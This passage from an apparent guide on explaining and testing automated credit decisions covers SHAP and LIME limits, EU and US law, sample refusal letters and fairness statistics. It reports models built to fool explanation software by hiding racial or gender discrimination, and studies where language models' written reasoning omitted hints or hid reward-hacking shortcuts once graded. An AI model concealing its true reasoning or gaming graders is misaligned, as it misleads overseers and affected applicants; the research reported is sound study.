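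LIME and SHAP both query the model about invented people. When they alter or replace inputs separately, they can produce odd combinations, such as someone who has lived at an address longer than they have been alive. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that recognises the invented people and behaves well only for them.

Slack and colleagues built such models to test whether the explanation software would expose them. They started with models that were as discriminatory as possible. The model for COMPAS, with 6,172 defendants, and a model for predicting violent crime in 1,994 American communities both used race alone. The model for German Credit used gender alone. The researchers then trained a detector to tell real records from the invented ones. The finished system applied the discriminatory rule to real records but used a harmless decoy for invented ones, such as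 the size of the loan instalments relative to income. The table gives the share of test cases in which a single decoy pushed the sensitive trait out of first place in the explanation.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% |

The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP. With two decoys, it succeeded in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on the communities data. The detector also misclassified some real records as invented, so the disguised models agreed with the discriminatory originals on 75% to 91% of real records, depending on the dataset. The versions built against LIME agreed on all of them.

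*SHLIME* (2025) returned to the COMPAS experiment to look for a defence. A defence against one known trick is useful, but it can't show that a developer hasn't found another. A simpler way to catch this kind of model is to compare its decisions for different groups. The model still discriminates against real people, so the comparison would expose it even if none of the explanations revealed the discrimination.

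Bordt and colleagues argue that a lender can get a convenient explanation without cheating, by choosing among several respectable methods, settings, reference groups and models. In one experiment on a diabetes dataset, two models of similar accuracy agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. The lender and the applicant have opposing interests, and nobody can identify a single correct explanation that the lender should have given. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. They accept that post-hoc explanations are useful when everyone wants the same thing, as when developers look for faults in their own model.

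The conclusion is right for discrimination, but it goes too far for a single refusal. If a clerk typed "four months" instead of "four years", the applicant can spot the mistake only if the lender mentions the address. And even if a decision has no unique true reason, particular statements about it can still be true or false, such as the statement that the model gives 604 at 45% card use. The lender mostly chooses which true statement to make, and it has less choice if it must commit to a method and a reference group in advance.

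### What the shares cannot predict

An applicant who reads that card use lowered their score by 51.7 points may well assume that using the cards less would raise it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference is unsafe for attribution methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference average. It is linear if each input's share depends only on that input's own effect whenever the model adds up separate effects.

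The theorems show that, for flexible models such as ordinary neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at telling whether a change in an input would raise or lower the output, or whether the output responds to small changes in that input at all. Increasing an input with a positive share may therefore lower the output, and an input with a share of zero may still affect it.

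In the running example, the shares depend only on the eight expected scores in the table, and most of those are averages over many people. Two models could have the same eight expected scores, and therefore the same shares, even if one gave a score of 604 at 45% card use and the other gave 560. The difference would average out if the second model gave higher scores than the first at other levels of card use.

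The theorems describe the worst case over a large class of models, and they do not apply to simple linear ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times to find it out. For an applicant who wants to know what to change, this favours a counterfactual search over Shapley values.

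*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the result to groups of features instead. A lender whose model used card balances, credit limits and the number of cards might report one share for card debt rather than dividing it artificially among the three.

### Testing an explanation before relying on it

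An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did. It is stable if it stays much the same when nothing relevant has changed. Fresz and colleagues divide stability into consistency, meaning that identical inputs produce identical explanations, and continuity, meaning that small changes in the input produce only small changes in the explanation. The lender could test for these properties as follows, using the comparison with all applicants:

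| Test | How to run it for the refused applicant | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add up the Shapley shares and compare the total with the gap of −90 | The division among the inputs |
| Replacement | Replace one input at a time with values from the reference group. The expected score rises by 65 for card use, 40 for income and 10 for the address | Effects that appear only when two inputs change together |
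| Repetition | Run the software again with new random numbers and see whether the main reason changes | An error that occurs every time |
| Small change | Change the income by a trivial amount. If the score hardly moves, the explanation should hardly move either | A stable but false explanation |
| Known rule | Run the software on a simple model whose formula the lender wrote itself, and see whether it recovers the formula | Failure on the real, more complicated model |
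| Counterfactual | Enter card use of 45% in the live system and confirm the score of 604 | A later change of model |

The replacement test supports the first Shapley calculation, because it puts the three factors in the same order. With approved applicants as the reference group, the rises would be 70 for income, 50 for card use and 10 for the address, which also matches the Shapley calculation for that group. The test confirms that each calculation is sound for its own reference group, but it doesn't establish which group the lender should use.

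Krishna and colleagues mention a more demanding test called Remove and Retrain. The developer removes the features that the explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much worse it performs. The test is expensive, and it is impossible for a bank that bought its model from someone else and can't retrain it.

Most of these tests need more than one applicant, so the lender should run them on a large sample of refusals, including many close to the cut-off, where a small error in a counterfactual could reverse the answer. There is no consensus on how to evaluate explanations, and Fresz and colleagues warn that different evaluation methods may contradict each other. The lender therefore needs to set its own pass marks, preferably before it sees the results. It might decide, for instance, not to name a single main reason if that reason changes in more than 1 in 20 repetitions.

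Passing these tests doesn't show that the model is good. Bordt and colleagues trained a breast cancer classifier that was 96% accurate, then trained it again on randomly assigned labels, from which it could learn nothing about cancer. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart, so only a test of the model itself could show which one to use.

### Using a model that people can read

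A lender could avoid much of this work with a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a points table. A table might start everyone at 680 points and subtract 70 points for an income below 25,000, 50 points for card use above 80%, and 10 points for less than six months at the address. The refused applicant would score 550. An officer could do this calculation on paper, and it would be a faithful explanation of the score because it is how the score was produced.

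The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in a 2019 article urging developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. She argues that a separate explanation cannot match a complicated model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the reader cannot tell which. She also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, especially where the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features, as credit records do.

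The first argument is very strong against LIME, which explains one model using another. It is weaker against a counterfactual explanation, which makes a single claim about the original model that anyone with access to that model can verify.

The usual argument for complex models is that they are more accurate. Krishna and colleagues observe that models such as deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy than simpler ones, and Bordt and colleagues accept that a restriction to readable models may hold back innovation. A lender can check the difference in accuracy by training both kinds of model on the same past loans and comparing their errors. If the points table does about as well, there is little reason to prefer the model that needs explaining. If it does much worse, using it would also harm applicants, because more of them would be wrongly refused or given loans they can't repay.

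Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties have opposing interests. A readable table may also contain an unjustified rule. For example, the line about the address could still shut out recent immigrants.

Even with a points table, the main reason for a refusal depends on the comparison used. The refused applicant lost the most points for income, 70 against 50 for card use. But suppose the average applicant lost 40 points for income and none for anything else. Compared with that average, the refused applicant lost only 30 extra points for income and 50 for card use, so card use is the main reason. The table's advantage is that the applicant can see both comparisons, if the lender is willing to show it.

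### How the methods score against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, try to connect the methods to the law. They selected ten methods that appear in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys and rated each from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. A legal expert among them worked out which properties each part of the Act requires. In their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must include the factors that mattered and leave out those that did not. It must also be stable, short and at least partly resistant to manipulation, but it does not have to cover the model's whole rationale.

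Their formula turns the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. It gives full weight to properties the law requires, 0.75 to those that are preferable and 0.5 to partial requirements, then averages the results for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Under Article 86, SHAP ranks first with 0.80, the average of 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, is second with 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which combines rules with SHAP, gets 0.67. The published ratings also give 0.67 to DiCE, a counterfactual method, and only 0.40 to LIME. SHAP also ranks first for the instructions that providers must give deployers and for the technical documentation.

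These figures are expert judgments. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one after reviewing the literature. They say that the scores "should not be interpreted as proof of legal compliance" and have meaning only relative to the other methods in the comparison. The rankings did not change when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this check did not test the ratings themselves.

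Some of the ratings are hard to reconcile with the research. SHAP gets 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, although Slack and colleagues used one decoy to displace the sensitive trait in at least 84% of cases. It gets 5 out of 5 for leaving out only irrelevant features, although Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a feature with a share of zero may still affect the output. LIME's rating of 1 for resistance to manipulation fits the evidence better.

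Averaging also lets a method rank highly despite failing a mandatory requirement. Anchors comes second for Article 86 with a stability rating of 1 out of 5, even though Sovrano and colleagues treat stability as mandatory there. Its brevity offsets the low stability rating in the formula, but an authority might not accept that. The comparison also leaves out readable models that make the decision themselves, so a lender cannot use it to judge whether a points table would serve better than any of the ten methods. It is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, which the lender would then have to test on its own model.

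### Written reasoning from language models

A lender might instead ask a large language model to read the whole application and recommend a decision. Many of these models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Training shapes this text, as it shapes the model's other output, and the text may not describe the process that produced the recommendation. It still looks like an ideal explanation because it is in plain language and comes before the decision.

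Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes experiments that tested this. Researchers added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases in which the hint had changed a model's answer. The written reasoning often justified the answer in some other way, without mentioning the hint. A model that relied on an applicant's surname could similarly write a careful paragraph about income and card debt.

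Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the written reasoning was exposed to the grading. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs that the model was taking improper shortcuts to earn a good grade rose by 26%, while words about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

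Neither company was studying loan decisions, so the figures don't show how often a lender's model would mislead an applicant. But they do suggest it would be a mistake for a lender to train its model to write reasons that the compliance department likes, because the reasons could sound better without any change in the decisions.

A language model's written reasoning counts as an explanation, but the lender needs separate evidence that it is faithful. The lender can get some by changing details in the application and running the model again. If the reasoning never mentions the address, changing the address should not change the recommendation. If it gives high card balances as a reason against approval, lowering them should make the recommendation more favorable. The lender would have to repeat each test several times, because language models can answer the same question differently. It would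 be easier to let an ordinary scoring model make the decision and have the language model put the Shapley shares and the counterfactual into words, since an officer can compare those words with the figures before the letter goes out.

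## Writing the explanation owed to an affected person

Once the lender has figures it trusts, it has to turn them into a letter the refused applicant can use. The leading judgment on what such a letter must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision.

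### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency appealed, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more.

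The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency in October 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that she could not work out from this how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined because it thought CK had already received enough information.

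CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had given CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages that all count alike.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could use these to test whether the explanation was true.

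There was good reason to test the information CK had received. It described her credit standing as very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court feared that the right to information would be useless if companies could supply false information unnoticed. It sent its questions to the CJEU in February 2022 and received the answer on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her first case.

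### What the Court requires

The CJEU held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system works and of the result it produced for them. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The Court reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people use their GDPR rights to comment on an automated decision and contest it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for it.

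The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The affected person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation transparent and intelligible enough if it told CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. A similar explanation would tell the refused loan applicant that card use of 45% would have produced a score of 604 and an approval.

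A counterfactual explanation works better as one part of a letter that also lists the data the lender used. A lender should not assume that the counterfactual is enough by itself, because the Court left that assessment to the national court. An applicant would not learn from a sentence about card use that the lender had also used their income and time at the address.

CK had been given contradictory information. If the agency had prepared a different, unfavourable profile for the phone operator, her general right of access to her data entitled her to see it. The agency also had to explain how it had arrived at the unfavourable result. The right of access covers errors in the data too, so the loan applicant could use it to discover that a clerk had typed "four months" instead of "four years".

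### Trade secrets

Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a company's business or trade secrets. The CJEU rejected this rule because EU law requires the interests to be weighed in each case, and a national legislature cannot fix the outcome in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the contested material to the data protection authority or the court. That body then decides how much the person may see, though secrecy cannot justify withholding all information.

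This probably protects the lender's exact formula and the thresholds inside the model, but it is hard to see how it could protect the applicant's own data or the main reasons for the refusal. The judgment is less clear about when a company must send material to an authority. Read literally, it requires a company to do so every time it withholds something. Authorities could hardly handle that many submissions, so in practice the duty will probably arise once someone complains.

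### Who finds out whether an explanation is true

The words "actually applied" mean that a false explanation breaches the GDPR, but the judgment does not settle who should detect one. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for the person to verify it. The CJEU answered this together with the questions about what the information must contain, and its answer covers only the contents. CK therefore has no clear right to the comparison scores the expert wanted. Those scores concern other people, so the agency could insist that a court or authority look at them first.

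Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need. An authority could enter card use of 45% into the lender's model and check whether the score was 604. A statement that card use was the main reason would be harder to verify, because the answer depends on the reference group.

But an authority will usually investigate only after a complaint, and someone who receives a clear, plausible and false letter has little reason to complain. CK noticed a problem because her favourable information contradicted the refusal. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) ask in *Explaining credit scores* whether the ruling improves transparency. The ruling should reduce the number of vague letters but does much less to prevent false ones.

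A later German ruling at least makes it harder for authorities to ignore complaints. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that an authority may choose how to enforce the law but must intervene once violations of a person's rights are established. The court did not order a particular remedy.

### A refusal within one minute

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), has since applied the judgment to the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. In October 2023, a man applied for an energy contract online through a service company. Within one minute he received two emails, one welcoming him as a customer and the other refusing him because of his credit rating. By his account, the agency had given him a risk score of 403, on a scale where higher is worse. A letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically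 refused anyone with a score of 400 or above.

The authority accepted that the supplier had to automate its decisions. Checking 6,000 applications a month by hand, at 30 minutes each, would take 3,000 hours, or the work of about 18 full-time employees. The supplier could therefore rely on the GDPR's exception for decisions necessary for a contract. The agency could not, because it had no contract with the man and was never going to have one. It did not have his consent either. The privacy group noyb (2025), which represented him, reports that the authority banned the agency from running such credit checks on him without his consent.

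Both companies had failed to explain themselves. The agency had sent the man a list of variables, with a note that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The supplier had told him that it refused him for insufficient creditworthiness, on the basis of the agency's score, and had referred him to the agency's information. The Datenschutzbehörde gave each company four weeks to provide an explanation that would:

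- disclose which of his data the agency used and the mathematical and statistical principles by which it calculated the score
- show how much each input mattered and how it affected the result
- describe what the score could mean for getting, keeping or losing a contract
- be easy for an average person to find and understand.

The second requirement goes beyond the counterfactual the CJEU suggested, because the man must learn about every input, not only one that could have changed the result. The order against the supplier also matters to any bank that buys its scores, because the bank cannot simply refer applicants to the supplier.

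The case also shows that objecting can help. After the man complained to the supplier, it offered him a contract on different terms in January 2024, but he had already signed a less favourable one with a competitor. He later wrote to the agency, which reviewed his score by hand and improved it. An early explanation that he was a few points over the limit might have kept him from signing with the competitor.

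In a separate case in August 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court also ordered KSV1870 to explain the procedure it had actually applied. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the court rejected the agency's argument that trade secrets protected the details of its algorithm.

### Fines for poor explanations

Two German authorities have fined companies for failing to explain why they refused people credit cards. The *Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit Jahresbericht 2023*, from Berlin's data protection commissioner, describes a €300,000 fine against a bank. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, lists news of the fine under 31 May 2023.

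Applicants to the Berlin bank entered their personal details, income and occupation in an online form, and the bank's system combined their answers with information from outside sources. The system rejected a man who had a good score from the credit agency SCHUFA and a high, regular income. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms but would not say why it considered him a poor risk. The Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit held that the bank should have told him what data it had used, which factors decided the outcome and how the criteria for refusal applied to him. In setting the fine, the authority took into account the bank's high turnover and its deliberate design of the process. It reduced the amount because of the bank's admission and its improvements to the process.

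The Hamburg fine was larger. According to *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an interim report by Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), a financial company had to pay €492,000 after its system refused cards to several customers with good credit. These customers, too, received answers too general to make the decisions understandable. The company accepted the fine, which would have been considerably higher if it had not cooperated.

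*Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the annual report of Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), divides the duty into two stages. When a company collects a customer's data, it must explain the criteria its system uses. If the customer is refused and asks why, it must also explain which factors were decisive in that case. A privacy notice can cover the first stage, but the second requires a separate answer for each person. One lender and the commissioner worked out wording for these answers that customers could understand and that still protected the lender's legitimate secrets. That makes it harder for other lenders to argue that they can't give clear explanations without revealing their own.

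The fines were for the answers given to applicants. Neither commissioner's account includes a finding that the systems had misjudged the applicants, so a lender with an excellent model could be fined for the same answers.

The law firm Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2025) mentions a fine of €2.7 million in a comparable case, apparently the Dutch authority's decision against the credit agency Experian. That case was mainly about collecting and using people's data without proper notice, so it is a poor guide to the fine for a bad refusal letter.

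### What the other laws require

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Explaining the system's role matters most when a human also took part in the decision. If a loan officer read the applicant's payslips and looked at the AI system's score, the explanation should make clear how far the officer relied on the score.

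Górski argues that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides the same right. The directive requires a clear and comprehensible explanation that includes the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The argument is convincing for consumer loans. But the directive does not protect a sole trader who wants a business loan, so Article 86 could still apply to the trader, as it could to a rejected job applicant.

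US law requires less explanation of the system but is stricter about the reasons. Regulation B expressly bars a creditor from saying only that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

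The commentary also allows a creditor that uses a scoring system to choose the reference group, comparing the applicant either with everyone who applied or with people who scored at or just above the cut-off. In the running example, similar comparisons gave different main reasons, card use and income. The lender can avoid most of this difficulty by naming both.

In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that issues Regulation B, applied these duties to complex algorithms. Under them, a lender could not defend itself by saying its model was too complicated to explain, or simply tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's current status before citing it. Regardless of the circulars, the regulation and its commentary require specific and accurate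 reasons.

A US lender could satisfy Regulation B by giving "card balances too high" and "income too low" as its reasons. For an applicant in Colorado, it would also have to describe the scoring system's part in the decision, in plain language and within 30 days.

### Three letters to the refused applicant

Suppose the lender's system refused the applicant without human involvement. The first letter is too vague:

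> Thank you for your interest in a personal loan. We use an automated scoring system based on your personal circumstances, your finances and information from credit agencies. Unfortunately, your score did not meet our current lending criteria, so we cannot offer you a loan.

The applicant learns that a machine was involved and little else. Almost any refused applicant could receive the same letter.

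The second letter is too technical:

> Our gradient-boosted model returned a score of 550, below the decision threshold of 600. The baseline expectation was 640, and the Shapley attributions relative to it were −51.7 for revolving utilisation, −29.2 for income and −9.2 for address tenure. We attach the model's 2,300 decision rules.

All of this may be true and very useful to an expert, but most applicants could not do much with it, and the attachment would not help them.

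The third letter is likely to suffice:

> We have refused your application for a personal loan. A computer system made this decision, and no member of our staff took part.
>
> The system compares your details with the records of past borrowers and gives you a score for how likely you are to repay. We lend to people who score 600 or more. You scored 550. The score is an estimate and can be wrong about an individual.
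>
> We used these details:
>
> - your income of 24,000 a year, from your application
> - your credit card balances, at 85% of your limit, from a credit agency
> - your four months at your present address, from your application.
>
> Compared with our other applicants, your card balances lowered your score the most, followed by your income. Your short time at your address lowered it slightly.
>
> If your card balances had been at 45% of your limit and everything else had been the same, you would have scored 604 and we would have approved the loan. At 60%, we would still have refused it. We cannot promise the same result in future, because your circumstances or our system may change.
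>
> We will correct any of these details if you tell us they are wrong. You can also give us your views, contest the decision and ask a member of staff to review it. We can tell you the name and version of the system. Our contact details are below, with those of the data protection authority, to which you can complain.

| Standard | Vague letter | Technical letter | Fuller letter |
|---|---|---|---|
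| GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet* | Fails: gives neither the data nor the reasons | Fails: not intelligible to the applicant | Probably passes, if every statement is true |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Fails | Probably fails: hard to understand, and omits the risks | Probably passes |
| AI Act, Article 86, where it applies | Fails: mentions the system but not the main elements of the decision | Probably fails: not clear | Probably passes |
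| US Regulation B | Fails: a low score is not a specific reason | Arguable: names the factors, but in language few applicants would follow | Passes on the reasons; the lender must add the standard federal notices |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Probably fails: no simple way to ask for details | Fails: not in plain language | Probably passes, if the lender sends it within 30 days |

The fuller letter leaves out the Shapley shares because applicants could mistake them for the points they would gain by changing something. Giving the order of the factors and a tested change is safer. The lender should still keep the shares, since an authority might ask for them to see exactly how much each input mattered.

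Naming the address is somewhat risky for the lender, because a recent immigrant might recognise the factor as unfair and complain. But the lender used it, and an applicant who does not know that cannot correct the four-month figure or object to the rule. If a lender would be embarrassed to mention a factor, it should reconsider using it.

The table assumes the letters are true. If the model would have given 570 at card use of 45%, the third letter would be false and would breach the GDPR, even though it would read just as well. The lender should therefore produce the figures by running the model that made the decision, and keep the results.

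### What lay readers understand

Lawyers can judge whether a letter meets a legal standard, but only tests on ordinary readers can show whether they understand it. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which state why the system reached its result, by asking 127 volunteers to predict a simple AI system's decisions. Those given counterfactuals predicted more accurately than those given no explanation, but no more accurately than those given causal explanations. The volunteers nevertheless found counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more.

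The result gives some support to the CJEU's suggestion, since counterfactuals did help. It also means that a lender can't use customer satisfaction to show that its letters work. The volunteers understood explanations about categories more easily than those about quantities, which is awkward for lenders, because income and card use are quantities.

In *"There Is Not Enough Information"*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) varied how much participants learned about an automated loan decision. Both the amount of information and how much participants thought they knew about AI affected whether they felt the lender had informed them adequately. In their comments, participants asked for consistent explanations that showed whether more of something helps or hurts and gave them something they could act on. The fuller letter is meant to do this, whereas the technical one leaves applicants to interpret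 the minus signs themselves.

More information can also make errors harder to see. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model, and showed only some of them how it worked. People who saw the workings of a model with only two inputs were best at predicting what it would do. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much to take in. The participants were using the model, not contesting its decision about them, so the finding may not carry over fully, but it is still a reason not to attach 2,300 rules to a letter.

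*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) examined the right to object in a loan scenario with 267 participants. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight affected these perceptions. A lender that explains a refusal well but hides how to appeal would therefore lose much of the benefit.

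These experiments measured predictions and opinions, and none followed real applicants through an appeal. A lender could test its own letters more directly by giving volunteers a short life history and a refusal letter with one wrong fact, then asking what they would do next. For example, the letter might list four months at an address where the person has lived for four years. If most volunteers missed the error or did not know how to report it, the lender would have to rewrite the letter, even if its lawyers had approved it.

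## Testing the system and recording the result

A clear and truthful letter leaves open whether the lender should be using the model at all. To find out, the lender has to test the model on many applicants and keep the results. It could work in this order:

1. State what the model is for and whom it will score.
2. Decide which results would be good enough, before seeing any.
3. Measure accuracy on suitable data.
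4. Compare the results for different groups.
5. Look for a version that does the job with a smaller gap between groups.
6. Decide whether to use the model, and record who decided and why.
7. Test again when something relevant changes.

### Setting the pass marks first

The lender might state that the system is meant to score adults applying for unsecured personal loans of up to 15,000 by how likely they are to fall three months behind on payments within two years. Test results for that use are little guide to how well the system would score applicants for car or business loans, where different people apply and default for different reasons.

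The lender should next set the pass marks, before it sees any results, because otherwise it could choose marks that the model meets. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, Article 9 will require providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand. Chance can also produce false alarms. If a lender makes 20 independent comparisons between groups that the model treats alike, and applies the customary 5% standard to each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰).

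Suppose the lender settles on these four:

- At most 5% of the borrowers it accepts fail to repay.
- At least 8% of people who score around 550 would fail to repay. Otherwise the cut-off of 600 is too strict.
- Each group's approval rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If it is lower, the lender must look for alternatives and justify any gap that remains.
- The system attaches the wrong person's credit file to fewer than 1 in 100 applications.

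### Accuracy among people who got no loan

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it has always refused everyone with a score below 600, its records contain no borrowers who scored 550. The model could perform very well when tested on those records even if most of the refusals were mistakes.

To get round this, the lender can use loans made when the cut-off was lower, or buy data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders. The best evidence comes from lending to a small random sample of people below the cut-off, but this costs money and harms borrowers who can't repay, so the loans should be small.

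Suppose the sample includes 400 people who scored between 540 and 560, and 48 of them fail to repay. That is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 15%, so the cut-off passes. If only 16, or 4%, had failed to repay, the cut-off would have been too strict.

The lender should repeat the calculation for each group, since a score of 550 ought to mean roughly the same risk for everyone. But if two groups default at different rates and the score is imperfect, the same score cannot mean the same risk in both groups while the lender also wrongly refuses the same share of good payers and wrongly accepts the same share of defaulters from each group. The lender has to choose which of these matters most and write down why.

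### Comparing approval rates

Suppose the lender tests the model on 1,000 applicants from the largest ethnic group and 1,000 from a minority that includes many recent immigrants. The model approves 620 of the first group and 465 of the second. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.465 ÷ 0.620 = 0.75.

That is below four-fifths, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests that a practice may be discriminatory. It has no special authority in lending, and it takes no account of the size of the sample. For that, the lender can calculate

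$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, p is the rate for everyone together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. For the lender this gives

$$z=\frac{0.620-0.465}{\sqrt{0.5425\times0.4575\times0.002}}\approx 7$$

If the model really approved both groups at the same rate, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 in about 5% of samples. A value of 7 would almost never occur by chance.

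| Approved, largest group | Approved, minority | Ratio | z | What the lender can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 of 1,000 | 465 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 7.0 | There is a real and large gap |
| 25 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 0.76 | 1.35 | Nothing either way |
| 62,000 of 100,000 | 61,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.6 | There is a real but very small gap |

With 40 applicants in each group, the ratio is almost the same but the evidence is far weaker. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 37 percentage points against the minority to 7 points in its favour. A test this small would miss a gap as large as the one in the first row about 7 times in 10, so a lender's report that it "found no significant difference" would be weak evidence that no such gap exists. With about 160 applicants in each group, the lender would detect a gap of that size 4 times in 5.

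Even in the large test, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.69 to 0.81, so the lender can be sure that a gap exists but not quite sure that the true ratio is below the four-fifths mark of 0.8. The lender should still treat the measured ratio of 0.75 as a failure, because it set the pass mark for the measured ratio.

The comparison also doesn't explain the gap. Members of the minority might have lower incomes on average, or the model might be penalising them for something that hardly affects repayment. The lender can investigate by comparing applicants with similar finances and by changing the model.

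### What a clean test proves

To check the credit files, staff trace 300 randomly chosen applications by hand and find that every file belongs to the right person. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, which just meets its pass mark. If it receives 50,000 applications a year, as many as 500 people could still be judged on a stranger's debts. With no errors in 3,000 cases, the limit drops to about 0.1%, or 50 people a year. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limits.

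One error among the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6% and the system would fail, even though the observed error rate would be only 0.33%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the system will handle. If staff checked 300 people with unusual surnames, they would learn little about how accurate the system is for people called Smith, whose files are the easiest to mix up.

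### Trying less discriminatory versions

The lender now looks for a version with a smaller gap. The loans it made below the cut-off help here, because each alternative would accept some people whom the present model refuses. Suppose it gets these results:

| Version | Accepted borrowers who fail to repay | Approved per 1,000, largest group | Approved per 1,000, minority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
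| Present model | 4.0% | 620 | 465 | 0.75 |
| Cut-off lowered to 580 | 5.3% | 680 | 550 | 0.81 |
| Time at address removed | 4.1% | 610 | 512 | 0.84 |
| Time at address replaced by rent payments | 4.0% | 615 | 535 | 0.87 |

Lowering the cut-off pushes defaults above the 5% limit. Removing the address factor barely reduces accuracy, so the lender would struggle to defend keeping it. Using rent payments works even better, but the lender would have to buy the data and decide how to treat people who live with their parents.

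The lender should then test the chosen version once more, on applicants it set aside at the start, because luck usually makes the best of several versions look a little better than it is. The lender also can't simply give the minority a lower cut-off, since discrimination law generally forbids treating applicants differently because of their ethnic origin.

This might not help the refused applicant, who lost only about 10 points for their short time at the address. The test found a fault in the model that matters to many people, but the fault probably didn't change the outcome of this case.

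### Recording the decision

The record might read like this:

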